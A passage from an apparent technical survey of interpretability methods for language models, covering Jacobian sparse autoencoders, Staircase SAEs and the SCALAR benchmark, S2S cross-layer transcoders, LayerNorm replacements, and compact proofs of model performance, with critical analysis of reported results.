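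An appendix gives exact statistics for the Jacobian SAEs' connections. Farnik and colleagues took 10,000 documents of web text and, for each pair of latents, collected the derivatives on all tokens where both were active.

| | Pythia-70m, layer 3 | Pythia-160m, layer 7 | Pythia-410m, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times a pair was active together: median | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Times a pair was active together: mean | 179 | 63 | 119 |
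| Average absolute derivative: median pair | 0.0087 | 0.0045 | 0.0007 |
| Average absolute derivative: mean over pairs | 0.0133 | 0.0072 | 0.0019 |
| Spread of a pair's derivative across tokens (standard deviation): median pair | 0.0022 | 0.0011 | 0.0003 |

Connection strengths are very uneven. In Pythia-410m, the strongest pair shown in the paper reaches a derivative of 0.40, almost 600 times the median pair's average. A fixed threshold is hard to compare between models because 0.01 is close to the median in Pythia-70m but about 15 times the median in Pythia-410m. The table doesn't cover ordinary SAEs, so it can't show how much of the unevenness comes from the penalty.

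The typical spread across tokens is roughly a quarter to two fifths of the typical derivative. This suggests that many connections have similar strength wherever they occur, which would make a single graph for the whole dataset reasonable. The evidence is weak, though, because half of all pairs were active together only a few times.

### The cost to reconstruction

A higher $\lambda$ makes the Jacobian sparser but the reconstructions worse. To measure the damage to the model, Farnik and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions and compared the rise in next-token prediction loss with the rise from setting the activations to zero. They found the best compromise at a $\lambda$ of about 0.5 for Pythia-410m and about 1 for Pythia-70m. At 0.5, the Jacobian for Pythia-410m was much sparser than with ordinary SAEs, and the model predicted text only slightly worse. In the two smaller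 models, all the quality measures they used deteriorated when $\lambda$ was above 1.

Almost all of the damage occurs in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues leave the reason open, but their set-up suggests one. The formula for the Jacobian contains the input SAE's decoder columns and the output SAE's encoder rows. After each training step, they rescale every decoder column to length 1, so the input SAE can lower the penalty only by changing the columns' directions. The output SAE's encoder rows can also shrink, which lowers every derivative but makes the output latents too weak to reconstruct $y$ properly.

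This affects how to read the trade-off on Pythia-410m, where the prediction score is an average over the two SAEs. The input SAE is nearly unharmed, so averaging makes the damage to the output SAE look smaller. The score also doesn't test the whole path that the connections describe, from input latents through the MLP to output latents.

Results also varied by layer and were generally worse in the middle layers. Farnik and colleagues suspect that each layer needs its own settings. Fillingham and colleagues later tuned $\lambda$ separately for each layer of a toy model, but found that interaction sparsity improved by only about 8.5% overall compared with TopK SAEs.

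### Interpreting the latents and their connections

Farnik and colleagues used an automated test called fuzzing to check whether the penalty made latents harder to understand. One language model reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes an explanation. Another sees the explanation and texts with some tokens highlighted, and judges whether those tokens activate the latent. Jacobian SAEs scored about the same as ordinary SAEs on every layer tested, which included all the odd-numbered layers of Pythia-410m and all the layers of Pythia-70m.

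Equal scores are weak evidence here. In an earlier paper with Thomas Heap, three of the four authors found that ordinary SAEs score roughly as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones, so the test could easily miss a moderate loss of quality. *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the post announcing the method on the forum LessWrong, also warns that fuzzing can be problematic.

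The test also says nothing about the connections between latents. To examine these, Farnik and colleagues took the 32 pairs with the largest average derivatives and looked at texts where each connection was strong. They show five pairs from Pythia-410m:

- Both latents fire just before "'t" in negative contractions, on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn".
- The input latent fires weakly on "there" and strongly on "may" or "would" after it, while the output latent fires on both.
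- Both latents fire weakly inside German proper names.
- Both fire strongly on the prefix "non-".
- Both fire in contexts to do with food service.

In four of the five examples, the two latents respond to the same kind of text. These look like features that the MLP strengthens or passes along, rather than new features that it builds from several others. The examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how common this is. They also leave open whether Jacobian SAEs make the more interesting computations easier to read.

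The same examples show that a large derivative doesn't always mean a large contribution. In the top example for contractions, the derivative peaks at 0.40 and the input latent at 19.4, while the output latent peaks at 6.2. If these peaks fall on the same token and the relationship is linear, the input latent contributes about 0.40 × 19.4 = 7.8, enough to account for the output latent's whole activation. In the top example for "there", the derivative is nearly as large at 0.33, but the input latent never exceeds 0.57, so it contributes at most 0.19 to an output latent that reaches 4.7.

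LIB's edge measure, which for most purposes was the derivative multiplied by the activation, would have ranked these two connections very differently. The Jacobian penalty is almost the same for both, so it discourages a steep connection from a barely active latent about as strongly as one that dominates the output.

Farnik and colleagues think that interpreting such pairs is subtle and leave it to future work. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought the paper would be much more compelling if it showed a clear improvement on some measure of interpretability or gave a striking example, and the post's author agreed.

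There is also disagreement about whether Jacobian SAEs can be compared with transcoders. Farnik and colleagues argue that the two methods provide different information. A transcoder latent indicates that the MLP does something related to a concept, while a Jacobian SAE indicates which few input features the MLP used to compute an output feature. They conclude that no meaningful numerical comparison is possible yet. One commenter replied that both methods are meant to find interpretable circuits and asked to see how their circuits differ. In principle, it seems possible to compare the methods on shared tasks by building a circuit with each, removing everything else, and measuring how well the model still performs.

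### Smaller or sparser

Counting entries above a threshold can be misleading, because dividing the whole Jacobian by ten would reduce the count without changing which latents depend on which. An L1 penalty shrinks all entries, so some of the measured improvement could reflect smaller entries rather than greater sparsity.

Without the length limit on decoder columns, training could reduce the Jacobian penalty just by rescaling latents. Doubling an output latent's decoder column and halving its encoder row and bias leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the latent's derivatives, as long as the TopK rule still selects the same latents. Fixing the column lengths prevents this. The derivatives can still be shrunk in other ways, but with some loss of reconstruction quality.

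To measure how much shrinkage occurred, Farnik and colleagues compared different norms of the Jacobian. The $L_p$ norm of a list of numbers is $(\sum |a_i|^p)^{1/p}$. A higher $p$ gives more weight to the largest entries, and $L_\infty$ is the largest absolute value. For example, the entries 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 have an $L_1$ norm of 8 and an $L_\infty$ norm of 4. Halving every entry halves both norms, while reducing only the four small entries to 0.1 lowers $L_1$ to 4.4 and leaves $L_\infty$ at 4. If the penalty makes the Jacobian sparser, the norms with low $p$ should fall much more than those with high $p$.

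Farnik and colleagues found this pattern on layer 4 of Pythia-70m, over a million tokens. The Jacobian became slightly smaller overall, but most of the change was in the small entries. They also repeated the threshold counts after dividing each Jacobian by its $L_1$ or $L_2$ norm, and the Jacobians were still sparser with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary SAEs. This is a good answer to the worry about shrinkage.

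*[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* reports trying about a dozen penalties. One of them, SCAD, seemed to give a slightly better trade-off than L1. It acts like L1 on small values but stops increasing for large ones, so it doesn't keep shrinking strong connections. The paper still uses L1 because it is simpler.

### The comparison with random transformers

Farnik and colleagues also trained both kinds of SAE on transformers whose weights they had reset to random values. A random network has learned nothing, so a method that uncovers learned computation should find less structure in it. With either kind of SAE, the Jacobians were less sparse for random transformers than for trained ones. Switching from ordinary to Jacobian SAEs also increased sparsity much more for the trained models. Farnik and colleagues take this as a sign that models acquire connection sparsity partly through training.

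The problem of scale also arises here and is more serious. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined that training only multiplied the MLP's output by some small constant. Every derivative would shrink by the same factor and fewer would exceed the threshold, so the trained model would appear sparser although its computation had the same structure. The commenter suggested reporting measures that don't depend on scale, such as the ratio of the $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms.

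Even those measures depend on the units of individual features. Suppose an output feature depends on one input feature with a derivative of 0.1. If the output activations were stretched threefold along that feature's direction, a retrained SAE would have a derivative of 0.3. This entry of the Jacobian would be larger relative to all others, although the dependence hadn't changed. Dividing each latent by its typical activation would remove much of this effect, and LIB did something similar when it rescaled the activations to variance 1.

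In reply, the post's author agreed with much of the criticism and pointed to the norm comparison in the paper. She considered dividing by the $L_4$ or $L_\infty$ norm more promising than dividing by $L_2$, which depends too much on the many small entries. She also agreed that the comparison with random transformers needed more data, but said she didn't consider it a central claim. However, the comparison does appear in the abstract, including in the version Farnik and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

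The published comparison of Jacobian norms looks at the effect of the penalty, so it doesn't settle whether trained models are sparser than random ones or only have smaller derivatives. The random-transformer result is suggestive, but a comparison that controls for scale would be a much better test.

### How much a derivative can miss

An input can have a large effect on an output even where the derivative is near zero, as the example for integrated gradients showed. Farnik and colleagues tested how often this happens by varying one input latent at a time over its usual range, holding the others fixed, and recording one output latent.

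Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, and 2% were neither. A JumpReLU is a function that is zero below some threshold, jumps at the threshold, and is linear above it. The proportion of straight lines was higher for Jacobian SAEs than for ordinary ones. The derivative of a straight line is constant, so it gives the exact effect of a change of any size.

They then subtracted 1 from input latents whose median value was 2.5 and compared the change in each output latent with the derivative. On layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the size of the derivative almost exactly matched the size of the change in 97.7% of 10 million pairs. In most of the other pairs, the derivative was near zero but the change was large, because the input latent was close to a value where the output latent jumps, and subtracting 1 pushed the output latent down to zero. These jumps probably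 come from the output SAE's TopK rule, which sets a latent to zero when it drops out of the 32 largest.

These results largely resolve the objection that derivatives are local, at least for changes of this size to a single latent. But the 97.7% is less impressive than it sounds. The median pair in this layer has an average derivative of 0.0007, so for many pairs the derivative correctly predicts almost no change. With 1,024 active pairs per token, the remaining 2.3% is about 24 wrong predictions, which could be a lot if a readable circuit for one token has a few dozen important connections. Weighting the pairs by the size of their effect would give a more informative figure.

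Varying one latent at a time also can't detect interactions. In the earlier example $y_2 = x_1 x_2$, plotting the output against either input gives a straight line when the other is fixed, even though the two inputs interact. If many of an MLP's computations have this form, almost every curve in the test could be straight and the derivatives could still depend heavily on which other latents were active.

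The Jacobian also misses connections through which an input latent keeps an output latent switched off, because its entries are zero by definition for any output latent outside the top 32. In the earlier absorption example, a latent for the word "short" suppresses the latent for "starts with S" in the next dictionary. When the suppression succeeds, the second latent is off and the entry between them is zero. The penalty therefore does nothing to make fully suppressive connections sparser, and a graph built from the Jacobian leaves them out.

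Many small entries can also matter together. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, another LessWrong post, points out that a latent in an ordinary SAE is usually slightly sensitive to a long tail of earlier latents, and that these weak effects can add up to a large one. An output latent with 32 inputs of 0.009 each would have no connections above a threshold of 0.01 but would still depend on all 32. One could check this directly by deleting the small entries, recomputing the output latents from the rest, and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. Farnik and colleagues did not include such a test, so their threshold counts show that large derivatives became rarer, but not that the remaining ones are enough to compute the MLP's output.

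### Does the method make the model sparser?

A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the method seems to sparsify the autoencoders' computation, when the goal should be to sparsify the language model's, and asked why one wouldn't simply prune the model's weights.

Training a Jacobian SAE does not change $W_1$ or $W_2$, so the MLP has as many connections between its neurons afterwards as before. The training changes which directions serve as inputs and outputs. LIB's rotation also left the network unaltered. Pruning changes the network itself, so any circuit found afterwards belongs to the pruned model. It also makes connections sparse between neurons that may each respond to several unrelated things.

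A change of coordinates can still reveal something about the model. If the MLP has no sparse description, a pair of SAEs can reach a sparse Jacobian only by reconstructing the activations badly. Farnik and colleagues found settings where the Jacobian became much sparser with little loss of reconstruction quality, which is evidence that the MLP can at least be described sparsely. The comparison with random transformers was meant to show that this depends on what the model has learned, so the comparison's unresolved problem with scale is important.

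The objection is stronger for the part of the computation that the SAEs miss. The graph omits whatever the two dictionaries fail to reconstruct, and the penalty favours leaving out features with many connections. A feature that truly depends on 30 others incurs a large penalty, so the output SAE might drop it or split it into pieces with fewer connections each. The graph would then look sparse because the dictionary had left out the dense part of the MLP's computation. Comparing which features an ordinary SAE and a Jacobian SAE recover would show how often this happens.

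### Gated MLPs, normalisation and attention

Farnik and colleagues' implementation handles one MLP at a time, and only MLPs of the GPT-2 type. That is a serious limit in practice because, as *Prox* (2026) notes, gated MLPs have largely replaced this type in modern language models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3. The most common version, SwiGLU, sends the input through two matrices and multiplies the results neuron by neuron:

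$$u = W_{\text{up}}\,x, \qquad g = W_{\text{gate}}\,x, \qquad y = W_{\text{down}}\big(u \odot \text{SiLU}(g)\big).$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry. Farnik and colleagues expect the extension to be fairly easy, and the formula itself is. By the product rule, the Jacobian for the active latents becomes

$$J^{\text{active}} = W_y^{\text{enc}}\, W_{\text{down}} \Big[\text{diag}\big(\text{SiLU}(g)\big)\, W_{\text{up}} + \text{diag}\big(u \odot \text{SiLU}'(g)\big)\, W_{\text{gate}}\Big] W_x^{\text{dec}} ,$$

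with the encoder and decoder again restricted to active latents. This needs four large matrix multiplications instead of three.

It is less clear whether gated MLPs have sparse Jacobians. A commenter on the LessWrong post cited evidence that transcoders work less well on gated models and suspected that Jacobian SAEs might too. The linearity results may also not carry over to gated MLPs. If one latent drives both $u$ and $g$ for the same neuron, and $g$ is large enough for SiLU to be nearly linear, the neuron's output grows with the square of the latent. The slope then changes with the latent's value, so the derivative at one point predicts the effect of larger changes less accurately.

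The restriction to TopK is more a matter of convenience. With other activation functions, the number of active latents varies from token to token, so the small Jacobians vary in size. An implementation would have to pad or mask them and decide how to spread the penalty over tokens with different numbers of connections. Farnik and colleagues give a reason to support other activation functions despite the extra work: TopK sometimes encourages latents that are active on a large share of inputs.

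Fillingham and colleagues have extended the formula in another direction, to the whole MLP block, which includes a normalisation step $h$ before the MLP and the addition of the result to the residual stream:

$$J^{\text{active}} = W_y^{\text{enc}}\Big(I + W_2\, \text{diag}(\phi')\, W_1\, \text{diag}(h')\Big) W_x^{\text{dec}} .$$

The identity matrix $I$ accounts for what passes through unchanged. The derivative of $h$ is diagonal only if the normalisation treats each dimension separately. The usual LayerNorm doesn't, because it subtracts the average over all dimensions and divides by their standard deviation. Its full Jacobian for a 1,024-token sequence in GPT-2 small has about 600 million entries, which Fillingham and colleagues consider too many to compute during training. They instead fine-tuned their toy model to use DynamicTanh, which applies a scaled tanh function to each dimension.

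A replacement may not be necessary. For one token, the Jacobian of LayerNorm is a diagonal matrix times a projection that removes the mean direction and the direction of the normalised activation vector. An implementation could apply this product directly to the $k$ active decoder columns without storing the full matrix.

Attention is harder because an output latent at one token can depend on input latents at every earlier token. The full Jacobian of an attention layer for a 1,024-token sequence would take about 2.25 terabytes. Restricting it to active latents helps, but with 32 per token there are still over 500 million pairs, compared with about a million for an MLP. No version of Jacobian SAEs for attention or gated MLPs appears to have come out by October 2026. An attention version would probably have to sample pairs of tokens, or hold the attention pattern fixed and penalise only the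 information that moves along it.

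## Sharing features across layers, and measuring how sparse the connections are

Another way to get sparser connections is to let neighbouring layers use the same latents. This needs no Jacobian, so it works between any two points in the residual stream, including across attention. In November 2025, Fillingham and colleagues introduced the Staircase SAE, which shares latents this way, and SCALAR, a benchmark that measures how much a model's predictions worsen as connections between two SAEs are cut.

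### One dictionary that grows with depth

Some features pass through several layers almost unchanged. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs trained separately on each layer of GPT-2 small. Every SAE from layer 0 to layer 5 had a latent for panic, and each of these latents had a correlation of at least 0.96 with its closest match in the next layer. Separate SAEs have to learn such a feature again at each layer.

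A Staircase SAE can learn the feature once. All layers share one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix, whose latents come in blocks of $n$. The first layer may use the first block, the second layer the first two blocks, and layer $i$ the first $i$ blocks:

$$z^i = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}[1..ni]\,(h^i - b^i_{\text{dec}}) + b^i_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat h^i = W_{\text{dec}}[1..ni]\; z^i + b^i_{\text{dec}} .$$

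With 512 latents per block, the first three dictionaries have 512, 1,024 and 1,536 latents. Each layer has its own biases. The decoder bias centres the layer's activations, and a large negative encoder bias can switch off a latent the layer doesn't need without disabling it in other layers. Switching off all the earlier blocks in every layer would produce a set of ordinary SAEs, so the design can represent anything they can. The extra biases add only about 1.5% to the number of parameters.

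Suppose the residual stream carries "starts with L" unchanged from one layer to the next. Both dictionaries contain the same latent, with the same encoder and decoder directions, so it can detect the feature in both places. One connection from the latent to itself then describes what the model did, whereas the split into "l" and "L" described earlier would need at least two. The Staircase design allows the single connection but doesn't enforce it, because a later block can still learn its own split version. The loss contains only the reconstruction error, so it doesn't penalize the extra connections.

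Fillingham and colleagues found that 55 to 75% of the latents active at a given layer came from earlier blocks. When they let each layer train only its own block, the later layers hardly used the earlier blocks, and this variant performed worse than ordinary SAEs. In the standard Staircase SAE, every layer trains the first block, so that block serves more than the first layer and may contain latents that are useful mainly in later layers.

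This means that the 55 to 75% measures how much the layers share a dictionary, not how many features pass through on a given token. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, who later developed Jacobian SAEs, trained a single SAE on all layers of a model at once. They expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. Latents were active at several layers over many tokens, but often at only one layer on any single token. The overlap between layers increased with model size. If Staircase latents behave similarly, many of the reused ones don't form the simple connection from a latent to itself. Counting how often the same latent is active at both layers on the same token would settle this.

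It's also unclear how common persistent features are. With a correlation threshold of 0.95, Balcells and colleagues found that more than half of GPT-2 small's features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites another 2024 finding that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged. The strict threshold may explain much of the difference.

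### How SCALAR works

SCALAR takes an upstream SAE and a downstream SAE and treats every pair of latents between them as a possible edge. It then goes through four steps:

1. Score the edges. As in LIB, an edge's strength is the root mean square of its integrated gradients, here over 576 points from the training data.
2. Keep the $n$ strongest edges and cut the rest. The cutting also works as in LIB: the benchmark computes each downstream latent with all upstream latents that have no edge to it set to zero. Downstream latents with no edges left stay at zero.
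3. Compare the resulting predictions with those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.
4. Repeat for many values of $n$, plot the divergence against $n$, and take the area under the curve.

The KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities $p$ and the cut-down version's probabilities $q$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} .$$

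The divergence is zero when the model and the cut-down version make the same predictions. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each and the cut-down version gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A small area means that the cut-down version's predictions stay close to the model's even with few edges.

Most of the experiments use a four-layer toy transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. Each ordinary SAE on it has 512 latents, so there are 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible edges between two SAEs. Fillingham and colleagues measured the divergence for 35 values of $n$ between 1 and 262,144, on 50 prompts.

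The area depends on how well the SAEs reconstruct activations as well as on how sparse the connections are, because imperfect reconstruction keeps the divergence above zero even with every edge in place. The area also gives every edge the same width on the axis. The first 1,000 edges take up less than 0.4% of the axis, so in most layers the area mainly reflects circuits with tens of thousands of edges. Two methods could differ a lot at 500 edges, where the circuit is small enough that a person might hope to understand it, and still have nearly the same area.

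### Absolute and relative scores

The absolute score is the area, and the relative score is the area divided by the number of possible edges. Suppose one pair of SAEs has an area of 20 and 100 possible edges, while another has an area of 30 and 200 possible edges. The first pair has the better (lower) absolute score, 20 against 30, but the second has the better relative score, 0.15 against 0.20.

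Fillingham and colleagues point out that either score can mislead. The absolute score can favour a small dictionary with dense connections. Adding latents that never fire improves the relative score. Enough of them to double the number of possible edges would lower the first pair's score from 0.20 to 0.10 without changing its circuit.

The choice matters a lot for Staircase SAEs because their dictionaries are larger. A Staircase pair has twice as many possible edges as an ordinary pair across an MLP block (the MLP with its normalisation step and the addition to the residual stream), and 2, 6, 12 and 20 times as many across the four full transformer blocks. But the curves for all methods stop at 262,144 edges. At the last transformer block, the relative score for a Staircase pair therefore divides an area that covers only a twentieth of the possible edges by the full number of edges. A Staircase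 pair with the same curve as an ordinary pair would appear to be 95% better. Extending the curve would make the relative score worse, because reconstruction errors keep the divergence above zero and the extra edges would therefore add area.

### Results on the toy model

The table gives the improvement over ordinary TopK SAEs, with negative numbers where a method did worse. Layers count from 0.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Published total | Total in common units |
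|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian SAE, MLP | −602% | 24.5% | 9.6% | −14.1% | 8.5% | 1% |
| Staircase, MLP block, absolute | 55% | −2% | −7% | −10% | 19.2% | 3% |
| Staircase, MLP block, relative | 77.8% | 49.2% | 46.5% | 45.1% | 59.7% | 52% |
| Staircase, transformer block, absolute | 7.0% | −64.5% | −107.4% | −125.5% | −29.5% | −64% |
| Staircase, transformer block, relative | 53.5% | 72.6% | 82.8% | 88.8% | 63.2% | 72% |

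The last column corrects what looks like an arithmetic error. The paper lists the scores for layers 0 and 1 in units of 10,000 and those for layers 2 and 3 in units of 100,000. One gets its totals only by adding these numbers without converting the units, which gives the first two layers ten times too much weight. After conversion, the advantage of Jacobian SAEs falls from 8.54% to about 1%.

The −602% at layer 0 is a large relative change in a small area, which rose from about 1,000 to 6,900. The other layers have areas between 40,000 and 160,000. Fillingham and colleagues suspect poor tuning, because the score jumped between a penalty weight of zero and the smallest positive weight they tried. At layer 3, no positive weight beat TopK. They chose the best of 12 weights for each layer using the SCALAR score itself, which if anything should have favoured the Jacobian SAEs.

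A variant of the benchmark partly explains the weak result. It compares the cut-down circuit with the model after both SAEs have replaced the activations, so reconstruction error affects the score much less. With the strongest penalty at layer 2, the area on this variant fell from 102,700 to 9,500, while the standard score rose from 156,900 to 402,700. The penalty made the connections much sparser, but it also made the reconstructions worse, which outweighed the gain in sparsity on the standard benchmark. The variant isn't a sufficient measure on its own, because an SAE pair whose output didn't depend on its input would score well without needing any connections.

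Much of the relative improvement for Staircase SAEs comes from dividing by a larger number of possible edges. Across the MLP blocks, doubling the possible edges gives a 50% improvement by itself, and only layer 0 improved by more. Across the transformer blocks, the larger divisor alone gives improvements of 50, 83, 92 and 95%, and again only layer 0 exceeded its figure. In the other layers, the absolute scores got worse, so a Staircase pair did more damage than an ordinary pair when both kept the same number of edges.

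### Results on GPT-2 small

Fillingham and colleagues repeated the comparison on three MLP blocks of GPT-2 small and report that the relative score improved by 38.7% but the absolute score worsened by 22.6%. The relative score's divisor had doubled here too, so equal curves would have given a 50% improvement in that score.

The test was also much coarser, using three prompts and at most a million of about 604 million edges. Dividing the published areas by one million gives an average divergence of 6 to 10 nats. A model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would diverge from GPT-2 small by roughly 8 nats. Most of the area therefore comes from circuits that had already lost nearly all of the model's behaviour, and comparing them gives little evidence about which SAE has the sparser connections.

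In a blinded comparison of 1,000 latents of each type from GPT-2 small, human judges preferred the TopK latent 348 times and the Staircase latent 342 times, and had no preference 310 times. On the toy model, Staircase SAEs also harmed its predictions less than other SAEs with the same number of parameters. So sharing latents seems to use parameters efficiently without making the latents harder to interpret. But the claim that it makes connections sparser has good support only at the first layer of the toy model.

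### Layer normalisation

Staircase SAEs can span a normalisation step without any changes. For the Jacobian penalty, the obstacle is that each output of LayerNorm depends on the whole vector, through its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are learned):

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, LayerNorm leaves the vector (1, −1, 1, −1) unchanged, because its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the first two entries grow to 7 and −7, the standard deviation becomes 5 and the output is (1.4, −1.4, 0.2, −0.2). The last two entries shrink to a fifth of their previous values, although their inputs didn't change. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that each component of a model thereby affects almost every later one.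 In a Jacobian between SAE latents, this effect appears as many small entries that are unrelated to which features the MLP reads.

DynamicTanh, the replacement that Fillingham and colleagues used in their toy model, comes from *Transformers without Normalization* (2025):

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta .$$

DynamicTanh squashes large values, as LayerNorm tends to, but it acts on each entry separately instead of computing averages, so its Jacobian is diagonal. Replacing LayerNorm with this kind of function need not make a model worse. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that a similar function, based on the Gaussian error function, outperforms both LayerNorm and DynamicTanh on images, speech and DNA sequences. The drawback for interpretability is that researchers are then studying a modified model.

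Baroni and colleagues went further and made the step linear by replacing $\sigma$ with a constant equal to its average. Removing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they removed one at a time and fine-tuned in between. GPT-2 small ended with a loss of 3.08 on held-out web text, compared with 3.01 for a copy that was fine-tuned the same way but kept its LayerNorm. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the losses were 2.51 and 2.48. On another text collection, the average loss of the XL model without LayerNorm rose to 130, apparently because it made extremely overconfident predictions on a few unusual sequences.

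A linear step can be merged into the MLP's input weights, so the Jacobian formula for a plain MLP would apply unchanged. Fillingham and colleagues mention this as an alternative to DynamicTanh. It looks like the better choice for existing models of this size, since it adds no new nonlinear function to explain.

### Training latents to predict the next layer's latents

Sharing weights forces layers to use the same directions, which may be too rigid if a feature's direction changes with depth. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) introduce a method called S2S in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. It gives each layer its own dictionary and trains that layer's latents to predict the next layer's latents.

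Each layer $t$ has a TopK transcoder that imitates the whole layer. It encodes the residual stream $h^{(t)}$ into latents $z^{(t)}$ and decodes these into a prediction of the next layer's residual stream. The next layer's encoder then turns the prediction into latents, and the loss compares them with the latents for the true activations:

$$\hat h^{(t+1)} = W^{(t)}_{\text{dec}} z^{(t)} + b^{(t)}_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \Big\lVert \text{TopK}\big(W^{(t+1)}_{\text{enc}}\, \hat h^{(t+1)} + b^{(t+1)}_{\text{enc}}\big) - z^{(t+1)} \Big\rVert_2^2 .$$

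Kaneko and colleagues train the transcoders in two phases. In the first, each transcoder learns to predict the next layer's activations with 64 active latents. In the second, they reduce this to 32 and switch to the loss above, working backwards from the output. The last transcoder learns to reproduce the model's next-token probabilities, and each earlier one learns to predict the latents of the transcoder after it, which stays frozen. Each transcoder receives input only from the current token, so it has to estimate what attention would have brought in from other tokens.

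This loss doesn't include the number of connections, so Kaneko and colleagues measured how sparse they were afterwards, using the matrix $M = W^{(t+1)}_{\text{enc}} W^{(t)}_{\text{dec}}$, which contains the virtual weights from one layer's latents to the next. For each source latent, they computed the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to the five largest connections. They tested eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Llama families, with between 124 million and about two billion parameters. On GPT-2 small, the top-five share was 0.50 for S2S, 0.35 for crosscoders, 0.27 for transcoders and 0.21 for ordinary SAEs. S2S had the highest share on all eight models, with an average of 0.54.

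The gain comes from the sparse target. On GPT-2 Large, Kaneko and colleagues took a copy from the same first phase and trained it for as many further steps as S2S, but kept the next layer's activations as the target. The copy's top-five share was 0.31, compared with 0.55 for S2S. S2S predicted the activations almost as well, leaving 14.2% of their variance unexplained, compared with 13.7% for the copy.

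Many latents must have the same strongest target, so a high share doesn't mean that each latent has its own successor. The dictionaries have 16 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, and $M$ has to pass through those dimensions. If every latent had a different strongest target, that target's average share could be at most 1/16, or about 0.06. But a top-five share of 0.54 implies an average of at least about 0.11 for the strongest target alone. Some of this overlap may come from features merging, but a few target latents with very large encoder weights would have the same effect, because they would dominate the weights from every source.

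Another control shows that a high top-five share doesn't guarantee good predictions of the next layer. Kaneko and colleagues trained a direct linear map from one layer's latents to the next, without going through the residual stream. Its top-five share was 0.77, well above that of S2S. They also measured how well a layer's latent scores, before the TopK step, predict the next layer's scores. The direct map explained only 31% of the variance, compared with 32% for copying the residual stream forward unchanged and 59% for S2S.

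To test causal effects, Kaneko and colleagues set the most active latents of one layer to zero and measured the change in the model's output. Across the eight models, this raised the KL divergence by 0.216 on average for S2S and by 0.185 for end-to-end SAEs, which train directly on the model's output and were the strongest competitor. On GPT-2 Large, zeroing other latents with the same total activation had a smaller effect, so the amount of activation removed doesn't fully explain the result. These experiments show that the active latents matter to the output. Unlike SCALAR, they don't test the connections between latents by cutting them and measuring the result.

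Kaneko and colleagues say that correspondence between layers is not the same as interpretability, and that their measures of correspondence overlap with what S2S optimises. They also ran a small test on GPT-2 Large of whether connected latents represent the same concept. One language model described 50 latents and their strongest targets, and another, which was not told which method each pair came from, judged whether the two descriptions matched. It judged that they did for 72% of S2S pairs, 48% of pairs from end-to-end SAEs and 2% of random pairs. They call this result preliminary, and have not yet tested the latents with human judges or traced one feature causally through every layer.

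## Penalising features that meet in the same neuron

The methods described so far deal with connections between latents but not with the neurons those connections run through. When several crosscoder latents are active on a token, each one pushes an MLP neuron up or down, and the neuron's nonlinear function acts on the total. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) penalises this mixing during training, so that a single latent supplies most of each neuron's input on any one token. The researchers call the resulting crosscoders "computationally sparse", a term Farnik and colleagues used for a different property, sparse connections between latents.

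The penalty comes from an attempt to turn a crosscoder into a mathematical proof about the model it describes.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

The simplest way to prove that a model reaches a certain accuracy on a dataset is to run it on every input and record the results. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is as long as the whole computation. Researchers who understand how the model works should be able to write a compact proof, which establishes a similar result with much less computation.

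In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models have one attention head and no MLP. They attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
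|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic and sub-cubic proofs are named for how the computation they require grows with the number of possible tokens. For the cubic proof, Gross and colleagues split the model into its attention paths and the direct path around them, and showed that they only had to check inputs with at most three different numbers. For the sub-cubic proof, they also used the fact that attention to a number depends almost entirely on its size. This let them group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for the group.

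The shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. But among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for models that fitted the explanation better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. In *40* (2025), an AXRP podcast interview, Jason Gross says the project began as a search for proofs and turned into a way to measure explanations, because proofs about networks are so hard to get. Only the time to check a proof counts towards its length, so researchers can spend as long as they like finding the explanation.

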